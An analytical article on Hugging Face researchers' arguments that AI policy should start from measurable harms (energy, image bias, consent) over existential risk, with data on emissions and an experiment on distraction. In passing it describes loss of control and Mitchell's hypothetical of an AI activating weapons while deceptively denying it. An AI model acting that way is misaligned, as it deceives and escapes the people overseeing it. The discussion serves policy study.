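# Hugging Face ethics researchers on existential risk and measurable AI harms

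## What the three researchers have argued since 2023

The company Hugging Face runs an online platform where people publish and download artificial intelligence (AI) models and datasets. It also employs researchers who study AI's effects on people and the environment. Sasha Luccioni, Margaret Mitchell and Yacine Jernite, who did much of their best-known work there, have argued since 2023 that AI policy should start from harms that can be measured now. They stress the energy AI systems use, the bias in their output, and the use of people's work and likeness without consent. They also defend the open release of models. Much of their argument is a reply to the scientists and company heads who asked governments in 2023 to treat AI as a possible cause of human extinction.

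Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Present harms are observable or measurable damage that AI systems already do to people or the environment. People who worry about catastrophe usually think it would come from either loss of control or misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they fail to prevent or stop it. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others, and a lot of misuse is also a present harm.

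A model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that a computer adjusts as it trains the model on data. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but a closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensee.

### The researchers and their posts

Luccioni holds a doctorate in AI. According to Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*, she left a research job at the bank Morgan Stanley in 2019 because she was unsure how to justify the technology's emissions and water use. She later became Hugging Face's first AI and climate lead, but has since left the company. Goldman (2026) reported in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that* that she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of the software company Salesforce,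 launched the Sustainable AI Group in May 2026. Luccioni is chief scientific officer of the firm, which advises companies on measuring the environmental impact of their AI, as she has long called for them to do.

Mitchell is Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist. Her early research included detecting neurological disorders from language and building communication tools for people who cannot speak, according to GoldLab Foundation's *Margaret Mitchell, Ph.D*. She dates her worry about AI to 2015, when she was at Microsoft. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) described giving an image-captioning system a series of photographs of an oil storage terminal explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, because its training data leaned towards cheerful remarks.

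Mitchell moved to Google in 2016, started its Ethical AI team and hired the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to co-lead it. With colleagues, she introduced the model card, a standard document for reporting a model's intended uses, limits and performance across groups of people. Google then fired Mitchell, and she joined Hugging Face. Silicon Republic reported that she would build tools there for finding bias in datasets.

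Jernite leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society. He has written with both of the other researchers, and his own research covers the governance of training data and the rules for open models.

In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and promised that it would stay open to every model builder. So the company that employs two of the three researchers has a commercial stake in open models, and Nvidia sells the hardware whose energy use Luccioni wants companies to disclose.

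### The two appeals of 2023

The first appeal came in late March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic and existential risks from technology. It asked developers for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The *FLI open letter* argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do so again. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures, Elon Musk's and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's among them, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Some notable signatures turned out to be fake, and some real signatories backed away from the letter.

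The second appeal came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, the statement proposed no measures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

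The pause letter cited a paper Mitchell co-wrote, and she objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she complained that the letter did not make clear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

### Luccioni: a misdirection of attention

Luccioni used the word "misdirection" for both appeals. She called the pause letter "essentially misdirection" in comments to Motherboard, VICE's technology section, which are preserved on the blog Birchtree. She said the letter drew everyone's attention to hypothetical powers of language models and offered a vague and ineffective remedy. She wanted developers to disclose more about training data and capabilities, or legislators to set rules on where and when anyone may use these models.

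Luccioni was harsher two months later in VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. She described the extinction statement as a way for companies such as OpenAI to control the narrative and divert attention from data consent, the legality of their systems and the false information they produce. She also thought the statement's main comparison was misleading. Climate change and pandemics are concrete and already affect millions of people, she said, while the destruction of humanity by AI is "very hypothetical".

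That last objection is weaker than it looks. The signatories named pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change, and a nuclear war large enough to threaten humanity is hypothetical in Luccioni's sense, because nobody has observed one. Governments still spend heavily to prevent such a war, and they would have to abandon nuclear arms control if policy could address only observed risks.

The charge about motives is stronger, since several signatories ran the companies whose conduct Luccioni wanted regulators to examine. But it fits the executives better than Bengio, a university professor, and a company can have a selfish reason to talk about a real danger. Whether such talk draws attention away from present harms is a separate, empirical question.

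Luccioni made her fullest statement of the case in a 2023 TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*. She began with an email from a stranger who told her that her work would end humanity. She answered that nobody, herself included, knew what would happen in 10 or 20 years, but that some "pretty nasty things" were already going on. She said that models contribute to climate change, that developers train them on art and books without the creators' consent, and that their deployment can discriminate against whole communities. She wanted a tool for each of these problems. CodeCarbon, which she helped to build, runs alongside training code and estimates the energy used and carbon emitted. "Have I Been Trained?", from an organisation founded by artists, lets people search huge training datasets for their own pictures and work.

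Luccioni's argument in the talk rests partly on uncertainty about AI's future and partly on what can be measured now. The uncertainty proves little by itself. If nobody knows what AI will do in 20 years, nobody knows that it will be safe, and a person can reasonably insure against a loss of unknown probability. The argument about measurement is stronger. A regulator can require a company to report its kilowatt-hours next month and check the figure, but in 2023 there was no comparable way to measure the risk of extinction. That is a good reason to begin with present harms. It doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small, and Luccioni didn't quite claim that it was. She hoped that tracking and disclosure would make future models more trustworthy, more sustainable and "maybe less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into". She was joking about the last of these, but Mitchell makes the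 same point seriously.

Luccioni's emphasis has changed little since. In a talk and interview in Hawaii in August 2026, she discussed data centres' carbon emissions and water use, and AI companies "remixing human creativity scraped off the web without permission or pay" (Maui News, *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI*, 2026).

### Jernite: the rules for data and openness

Jernite has published little that addresses existential risk directly. He helped organise data handling for BigScience, the collaboration of about a thousand researchers that built the open language model BLOOM, and has since pressed for public documentation of training data. His disagreement with people who fear catastrophe shows mainly in the debate on open-weight models. Some of them want to restrict such models because nobody can recall one after release. Defenders of openness respond by asking about marginal risk,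 which is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. Jernite and Luccioni have written papers together, but that does not establish that he shares her view of the 2023 appeals.

### Mitchell: one method for both kinds of risk

Mitchell has never simply dismissed existential risk. In July 2023 she advised Democratic members of the US House of Representatives to start with people's rights and work out from there what a system must not do (written version in Mitchell (2023), *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*). In a statement to a Senate forum that November, she applied this approach to extinction, the largest case, and placed it under a right to existence. Her list also covers privacy and discrimination, and she does not put extinction first.

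In her 2024 testimony, Mitchell acknowledged the divide over whether to prioritize current harms or long-term existential risk, but wrote, "I believe the solutions are largely the same." She reasoned that developers train a model so that it will do things like those in its training data. A model trained on pictures of children can probably generate such pictures, and one trained on bomb-making instructions or bigotry can probably produce those too. She applied the same reasoning to an extreme case, writing that a system is most likely to activate weapons while generating deceptive explanations that it has not done so if its training data contain similar content.

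Mitchell therefore proposed that scientists vary the training data under controlled conditions, measure how the model's behaviour changes, and repeat the tests step by step as models grow. The method has a precedent in ablation studies, in which researchers remove or alter one input at a time to find out what it contributes. With enough results, developers could predict how a new dataset would affect a model's behaviour and exclude data that would cause behaviour they do not want. She asked Congress to fund this work and to require companies to document their data, if necessary by confidential disclosure to independent parties.

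Mitchell offered a chart for use before training begins. Its columns list users and people affected by the system, with each group divided into those the makers had in mind and those they did not. Its rows list intended and unintended contexts of use, plus out-of-scope uses, where the system will not work. The example here is an image describer for blind people, like the ones Mitchell worked on at Microsoft. The entries are hypothetical, except for the cheerful remark about a disaster, which is based on what happened in 2015.

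| | Intended users | Unintended users | Affected people the makers had in mind | Affected people they overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended context** | A blind person learns what is in front of the phone | A sighted person captions holiday photographs | Photographers who agreed to supply training pictures | A companion who no longer has to describe the street |
| **Unintended context** | A blind person points the phone at a fire and hears a cheerful remark | A stalker logs who enters a house | Photographers whose private details turn up in captions | Passers-by whom police track through descriptions of a crowd |

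Mitchell expects the benefits to lie in the upper row and the problems in the lower one. Developers can use each filled cell to choose a test. Once somebody has written down the fire, the developers know to try the system on pictures of disasters, and they know which score matters. With fires, as in Mitchell's own example of cancer detection, it may matter more to catch real cases (recall) than to avoid false alarms (precision).

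The chart covers accidents and misuse well. It fits loss of control badly, because every cell describes a person using the system, whereas in a loss of control the trouble comes from the system doing something nobody chose. An analyst could add loss of control to the lower row, but nothing in the chart would prompt them to. Mitchell concedes in the caption that results in unintended contexts are unpredictable.

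Her policy list also overlaps only partly with measures against catastrophe, so "largely" is a bit generous. Stepwise testing, whistleblower protection and documented research into foreseeable harms before development would all help prevent catastrophe. She wrote that such research can determine whether a company should develop a technology at all, which is close to what the pause letter's signatories wanted. But paying artists and labeling synthetic media would do nothing about loss of control.

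### Does training data predict behaviour?

Mitchell's case rests mainly on the link between a model's training data and its behaviour. She reported that researchers agree a model can learn to do something if the data contain it, but disagree about whether it can also have "emergent" properties, meaning abilities with no counterpart in the data.

The presence direction is enough to warn that a model may do harm, but a developer needs the disputed absence direction to promise that it won't. This matters even for present harms. A model trained on ordinary portraits and lawful pornography can combine the two into non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent), even though the data contained no such picture of the victim. It matters more for existential risk, because nobody can learn from the first failure.

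Mitchell's scepticism about emergence has good grounds. Google had said that its model PaLM could translate between Bengali and English without having seen parallel sentences in the two languages. Mitchell doubted this because developers seldom know their training data that well. She also cited Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* whether sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes a task that needs ten correct steps in a row with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, success on the whole task goes from about 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so a chart of whole-task scores shows a leap even though the underlying skill grew steadily.

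This helps Mitchell's programme, because a tester who measures each step can anticipate a sudden jump in performance on the whole task. The consequences of an attack can still jump, however, even if skill improves gradually, because an attack that takes ten steps works only when all ten are correct.

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so the proofs cannot have been in any dataset. This is the strongest challenge to the idea that models do only what resembles their training data. Many of these proofs probably recombine familiar techniques. But if "similar content" includes any new combination of known steps, inspectors can no longer tell from the training data what a model will be able to do. A novel plan for an attack would also be a new combination of known steps. Measuring the data, as Mitchell advises, can still find some dangers early, but it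 cannot rule out the others.

### Stochastic parrots

A related premise comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which the pause letter's drafters cited. Mitchell co-wrote the paper, which asked how big a language model should be, under the transparent pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell. The phrase "stochastic parrots" expresses the view that a language model strings words together according to how they combine in its data, without reference to what they mean. The paper recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost first, curating and documenting datasets instead of "ingesting everything on the web", and examining a project against people's values before starting it. The later Hugging Face work continues its themes of energy, bias and documentation.

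The phrase "stochastic parrot" is dated as a description of current systems, though readers often use it to ridicule existential risk, reasoning that something that understands nothing cannot plot. The blogger segyges pointed out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the paper's definition covers systems "trained on string prediction tasks", and that developers now also train the leading models by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts a task, something outside the text scores the attempt (a computer can run a program and check whether it works), and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's behaviour then depends on more than the word patterns in its data. Documenting the texts is therefore no longer enough for Mitchell's programme, and auditors would also need the tasks and scoring rules.

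The claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" that don't understand what they write was never very reassuring. As Mitchell's own example shows, a system that only imitates stories about deception and launch codes can still kill people if someone connects it to real weapons. Few of the paper's recommendations depend on that claim; a model's electricity, for example, costs the same whether or not the model understands meaning.

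### General systems and autonomous agents

Mitchell objects to the leading laboratories' aim as much as to their methods. Several of them are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly everything a person can. In her July 2023 statement to the House Democrats, she said that models built for particular tasks suit human values best, and that "ill-specified, so called 'general' models", with values added afterwards, were exactly the wrong direction. In her 2024 testimony she went further and called "general purpose" a myth. She wrote that developers who call a system general are declining to specify its tasks, and that they collect data by sheer volume because they have no task to select it for.

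This remark has aged badly as a description of what such systems can do, since people use a single model for a very wide range of work. It still holds for testing, because nobody can list every context for a system with no stated purpose, so there is no limit to the number of cells in Mitchell's chart. People who fear loss of control similarly complain that developers are building something whose behaviour they cannot specify or fully check.

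The two camps come closest on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user. In 2025 Mitchell and Luccioni, with their colleagues Avijit Ghosh and Giada Pistilli, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control passes from person to machine. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code without human-set limits. They argue that the risk to people rises with each transfer of control and outweighs the benefits at the highest level. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other systems.

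They reached that conclusion without waiting for a fully autonomous agent to injure anyone. They reasoned from a trend, an analogy and the size of the possible loss, as the signatories of the extinction statement do. The position fits easily with Mitchell's testimony, but Luccioni's support for a call to stop building fully autonomous agents because of what they might do is harder to reconcile with her 2023 complaint that a danger was "very hypothetical". She may have changed her mind a little, or she may think that an agent with access to real systems is near enough to count as a concrete danger.

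## Studies that measure energy use, bias and consent

Luccioni said in a 2023 TED talk that researchers can measure AI's harms now, and she, Mitchell and Jernite have helped develop ways to measure them. Energy use is the easiest of these harms to measure, at least for anyone with access to the hardware.

### From watts to tonnes of carbon

Developers train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that each draw a known amount of power at full load. Researchers multiply a chip's power by the hours it runs to get the energy it uses in kilowatt-hours (kWh). They then multiply that energy by the carbon intensity of the local electricity, which is the amount of greenhouse gas that power stations emit per kWh. They express the resulting emissions as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

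In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated the emissions from training BLOOM, an open model that BigScience trained on a public supercomputer in France. The chips ran for 1,082,990 GPU-hours at a rated 400 watts each, using 433,196 kWh. French electricity emits only about 57 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh, so this produced 24.7 tonnes. Adding 14.6 tonnes for cooling, networking and idle servers, and 11.2 tonnes for a share of the equipment's manufacturing emissions, roughly doubled the total to 50.5 tonnes.

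The 50.5-tonne estimate is probably a little high. Luccioni and colleagues' two electricity figures add up to 690,000 kWh, but they also metered the cluster and found that it drew about 200 kilowatts in total during training, or roughly 568,000 kWh over the 118 days. The difference may arise because a chip's rated 400 watts includes some power that they counted again as idle. Correcting for this would lower the estimate by about seven tonnes.

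The choice of grid matters far more. Training BLOOM used more electricity than training OPT, a Meta model of about the same size, but emitted roughly a third as much carbon. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later model, compared several models as if all had run on average US electricity, at 385 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh. At that rate, BLOOM's 433,196 kWh would have produced 167 tonnes.

Outsiders' estimates of training emissions can be far off when they have to guess the source of the electricity. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's carbon emissions at 220 tonnes, against published figures of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about the training location and electricity supply. The same study estimated GPT-4's training emissions at about 15,000 tonnes, roughly 300 times the lower published figure for BLOOM. That agrees with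 an earlier estimate, but OpenAI has not published a figure to confirm either.

### Energy per answer

A model is trained once, but inference uses energy with every request. Luccioni and colleagues also ran BLOOM on a rented Google machine for 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours (Wh) per request. Around three quarters of that energy went on keeping the model in memory, whether or not anyone was using it, so the average per request would have been lower on a busier machine.

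In *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell compared the energy use of 88 models across ten tasks. They gave each model 1,000 inputs from each of three datasets, repeated every run ten times on the same type of chip, and recorded the energy with CodeCarbon. Average energy use per 1,000 inputs was 0.002 kWh for sorting texts into categories, 0.047 kWh for generating text and 2.9 kWh for generating images. The least efficient image generator used 11.5 Wh per image, about half a smartphone charge. An early version of the paper gave this as nearly a full charge, but the US Environmental Protection Agency later revised its estimate of the energy needed to charge a phone.

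Luccioni and colleagues also compared specialised models with general-purpose ones. Answering 1,000 science questions by picking out a passage emitted 0.3 grams with the most efficient specialised models and 10 grams with general-purpose models. They saw no convincing case for using general models where the task is well defined, as in web search. That supports Mitchell's preference for task-specific systems, but only as a way to cut emissions, and a small classifier cannot do most of what people now ask of a chatbot. The absolute numbers are also dated, because the models are from 2023 or earlier. In the tests, the models generated only ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per text and handled one request at a time, whereas a commercial service processes many together.

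Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's later project, AI Energy Score, ranks open models by the energy they use for 1,000 queries. Its December 2025 round tested "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Metz and Bass (2025) reported the results for 40 open models in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*. Models using reasoning consumed 30 times more energy on average than those that lacked it or had it switched off. Turning reasoning on increased the energy used by a small version of DeepSeek's R1 from 50 Wh to 7,626 Wh for the same 1,000 prompts, and by one of Microsoft's Phi 4 models from about 18 Wh to 9,462 Wh. Most of the increase came from generating the extra text.

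AI Energy Score runs every test on the same type of Nvidia chip, which makes it good for comparing models. However, it counts only the GPU's energy, and it measures energy per answer whether or not the answer is right. Switching reasoning off therefore saves the user nothing if the model then gets a hard problem wrong.

### What the companies disclosed

Luccioni's team and other outsiders cannot run these tests on closed models. The University of Michigan (2026) offers its own measuring software and ranking, but these also cannot cover queries to proprietary models in private data centres, so the public depends on the companies for that information.

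Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain the figure, and Luccioni told WIRED that he "could have pulled that out of his ass" (Taft, 2025). Taft reported that experts wanted to know what counts as an average query and whether the number included image generation, training or server cooling.

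Two months later, Google gave much more detail, estimating that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, described this as the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, noted that the AI chips accounted for 58% of the energy. Processors and memory used 24%, and spare capacity and the building used the rest, so a test that meters only the GPU may miss about two fifths of the total. Google also reported that the energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

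Google reported the energy use of a median prompt, but calculating a yearly total requires the mean, which a small number of very long requests can pull far above the median. Google also reported 0.03 grams of carbon per prompt, which implies about 125 grams per kWh. This is a third of the US average because Google credits itself with the clean power it buys.

Still, Altman's number was probably about right for an ordinary chat. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had independently estimated in February 2025 that a typical ChatGPT query used 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the commonly quoted 3 Wh. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues calculated a median of 0.31 Wh for large, efficiently run services. They found that well-known public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because of unrealistic assumptions about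 operating conditions. But they also estimated that long reasoning or agent requests use over ten times as much energy as ordinary ones, and could more than double total energy use if they made up 10% of requests.

The energy used by an ordinary chat query is therefore becoming a poor guide to AI's total energy use. In October 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures from Altman, Google and Epoch AI, although people had handed far more work to agents over the previous year.

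### From one request to a yearly total

If a chatbot receives one billion requests a day and each uses 0.34 Wh, Altman's figure, it consumes 340,000 kWh a day, or 124 million kWh (124 gigawatt-hours, GWh) a year. The table shows the emissions on three electricity supplies: the French grid that powered BLOOM's training, the US average that Meta used, and gas generators at the data centre. The gas generators are assumed to emit 640 grams per kWh, the default in the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*. The last row shows the emissions if one request in ten needs 20 times the usual energy.

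| Requests per day | Electricity per year | French grid (57 g/kWh) | US average (385 g/kWh) | On-site gas (640 g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 124 GWh | 7,100 tonnes | 47,800 tonnes | 79,400 tonnes |
| 5 billion | 621 GWh | 35,400 tonnes | 238,900 tonnes | 397,100 tonnes |
| 5 billion, a tenth of them long | 1,799 GWh | 102,600 tonnes | 692,800 tonnes | 1,151,600 tonnes |

The largest result is more than 160 times the smallest, though all of them assume the same 0.34 Wh per query. The number of requests, the share of long requests and the source of the electricity matter more than extra precision in the per-query figure, and companies disclose them less often.

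An individual user's queries take little energy. Willison (2025) calculated that one query, at Altman's estimate of its energy use, matches 5 to 10 seconds of streaming Netflix. Fifty such queries a day use about 6 kWh a year, while a German household uses 3,000 to 3,500 kWh, by Adolf's figures. Many other changes would cut a person's emissions more than using a chatbot less.

UNU's *AI’s Environmental Cost, Made Visible* cites the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than Japan's total electricity consumption and about 3% of the world's. The projection covers all computing, not just AI. Even the figure in the last row of the table is less than 0.2% of that total, so ordinary chat cannot explain the building boom, and a low figure per prompt doesn't show whether the boom is a problem. The burden is also concentrated in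 areas near data centres, where a Bloomberg investigation cited by Metz and Bass found that wholesale electricity prices had risen by up to 267% in five years.

### Missing data as part of the problem

When people call her estimates uncertain, Luccioni replies that companies hold the data that would settle the matter. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have become less open about environmental impact just as public demand for figures has grown. Rough estimates then spread through the press and scientific papers without their original caveats. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

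This is a strong argument for compulsory disclosure, but it is not evidence that the hidden numbers are high. The widely quoted figure of 3 Wh was about ten times too high. Luccioni has also repeated doubtful figures. Maui News reported that, in her August 2026 talk in Hawaii, she said every 20 to 50 questions to a chatbot use the equivalent of a half-litre bottle of water. That is 10 to 25 millilitres per question, about 40 to 100 times Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres. Some of the gap may exist because Google left out the water that power stations use, but her audience would not have known that a much lower figure existed.

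In September 2026 Luccioni's firm, the Sustainable AI Group, introduced CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of closed models when companies don't publish it. CLEER uses data from more than 2,400 test runs of open models on known hardware. It matches each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, then uses their results to estimate a likely range of energy per token. *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?* (Saporiti, 2026) covered the method in the Italian press within two weeks. CLEER is a reasonable stopgap, but it assumes that models with similar observable performance use similar amounts of energy, which only the companies can check.

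### Bias in generated images

Bias is harder to measure than energy use because no instrument measures it directly. All three researchers worked on *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), an attempt to measure bias in three image generators: the open models Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and OpenAI's closed DALL·E 2. The team asked each system for a "photo portrait" of a person in each of 146 professions from US labour statistics, and generated 210 pictures per profession from each system.

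Luccioni and colleagues refused to count the women and the Black people in the pictures, because an invented person has no gender or ethnicity and nobody can read either reliably from a face. They instead made a reference set of 2,040 pictures from prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender, such as a Black woman at work. A second model turned every picture into a list of numbers describing the person's appearance, and a clustering program sorted the reference pictures into 24 groups of similar ones. The researchers then assigned each profession picture to the group it most resembled.

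One of the 24 groups, formed mostly from pictures prompted for white men or people of unspecified gender, received 40% of all the profession pictures. Women hold 47% of US jobs in the middle fifth of professions, but pictures resembling the "woman" prompts made up 32% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's output for those professions, 23% of version 2's and 6% of DALL·E 2's. In the professions with the largest share of Black workers, 22% on average, pictures resembling the "Black" prompts made up about 16% to 17% of the output of the two Stable Diffusion versions and 4.5% of DALL·E 2's. All three systems followed the pattern of the real labour market, and DALL·E 2 exaggerated it most.

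The method avoids labelling individual faces, but the comparison with labour statistics reintroduces the categories because it treats resemblance to "woman" prompts as a stand-in for the share of women. The model that described the pictures also has its own biases, and the researchers could not rule out that OpenAI was altering users' prompts. The gaps for DALL·E 2 are too large for these problems to explain. However, the study measured only what the systems draw, not whether the pictures change who applies for a job or who gets hired. People also disagree about whether a generator should match today's workforce or improve on it.

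Progress since then has been uneven. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight image models and found that all except the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, depicted men and women in fairly balanced numbers but still did badly on racial diversity. When prompted for several people in one scene, the models tended to reproduce stereotypes about who does what. All eight are open-weight models from 2022 to 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the leading commercial generators of late 2026. Those are harder to audit, and DALL·E 2's scores are a reason not to assume that closed systems are fairer.

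### Consent and opting out

Whether a person consented to the use of their work is partly a matter of record, but it is hard to find out whether a dataset contains that work. Artists can use "Have I Been Trained?", the search tool from Luccioni's TED talk, to look for their pictures in datasets and ask that they be kept out of future training. Stability AI agreed to honour these requests for the third version of its model, Stable Diffusion.

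Jernite worked on similar tools for text and code. BigScience built a search engine for the 1.6 terabytes of text behind BLOOM, so that anyone could look up a phrase and see which source it came from. Jernite also led a proposal under which the organisations that hold texts would keep control of them and could later withdraw them, but BigScience put only part of it into practice. BigCode, a project of Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, collected computer code in a dataset called The Stack, using only code whose licences allow wide reuse. On a page called "Am I in The Stack?", programmers could enter their username on the code-sharing site GitHub and see which of their projects the dataset contained. If they objected, BigCode left their code out of the next version. Before training its model StarCoder, BigCode applied the requests it had received. It also offered a search tool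 for checking whether the model's output copied someone's code.

These projects show that a developer can let people inspect the training data and still produce a useful model. But an opt-out affects only later versions. A finished model has already been trained on the person's work, and the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. No one can recall copies of a dataset or open-weight model that other people have downloaded, which is a problem for researchers who favour both consent and open release. Opting out also leaves the task to people who never agreed to be included. They must first learn that the dataset exists, and their request may miss copies of their work that others have posted elsewhere. An opt-in rule would avoid most of these problems, but datasets would be much smaller.

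US law has not settled whether AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. One of the judges, however, said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, leaving open whether developers of generative AI need permission.

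### Size and priority

Measuring a harm does not make it more important than an unmeasured one. To rank energy use against extinction, a government would need to compare them in similar terms. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, so the largest total in the table above, 1.15 million tonnes, would cost the world roughly $220 million a year. A government could reasonably regulate to reduce damage that large. Human extinction would kill more than eight billion people. The expected loss would be about 8,000 lives a year if AI had a one in a million chance of causing extinction each year, but less than one life a year if the chance were one in ten billion.

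The ranking therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, which cannot be measured with electricity meters or image tests. People who fear catastrophe cannot measure it either, and multiplying a guessed probability by eight billion people can justify almost any policy. This is a fair reason to distrust such calculations, but leaving catastrophe out because nobody can measure its probability amounts to guessing that it is zero.

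Of the three, consent is the least suited to calculations of harm, because the case for it doesn't depend on the amount of damage. Someone who thinks developers owe artists a say in how their work is used will want a rule requiring it even if the artists lose very little money.

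## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract, and whether they are speculative

Luccioni made two separate claims when she called the 2023 appeals a misdirection. The first is a causal claim that talk of extinction takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. The second is a claim about evidence, that extinction by AI is hypothetical whereas bias and emissions are real. Other critics treated the two as one. *Big bang, low bar* cites a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and a *Washington Post* article that called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk".

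The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract and the claim that they are speculative can each be true without the other. A real threat, such as a war, can draw money away from other problems, while a baseless scare can pass without reducing funding for any other cause.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

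One group in each experiment read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that their tone would be consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. Participants gave all three ratings only in the third experiment.

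The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, where a negative number would suggest distraction. The P values in brackets, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, give the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

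| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to test their earlier findings, and this one did not replicate. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for impact, so the headlines might have lowered concern slightly, but probably not by 0.4 points. Participants in every group of that study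 rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

The experiments have limits. People gave their ratings after reading five headlines once, and by 2024 many of them had presumably been hearing about extinction for a year. They could also rate bias and extinction nine out of ten each. Distraction is about how people divide limited resources such as time and money, and the ratings did not require them to do that. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes drew the suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

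Campaigners have found it hard to interest people in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not mobilised the public in a sustained way, and that people become more concerned about AI when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to distract the public from present harms.

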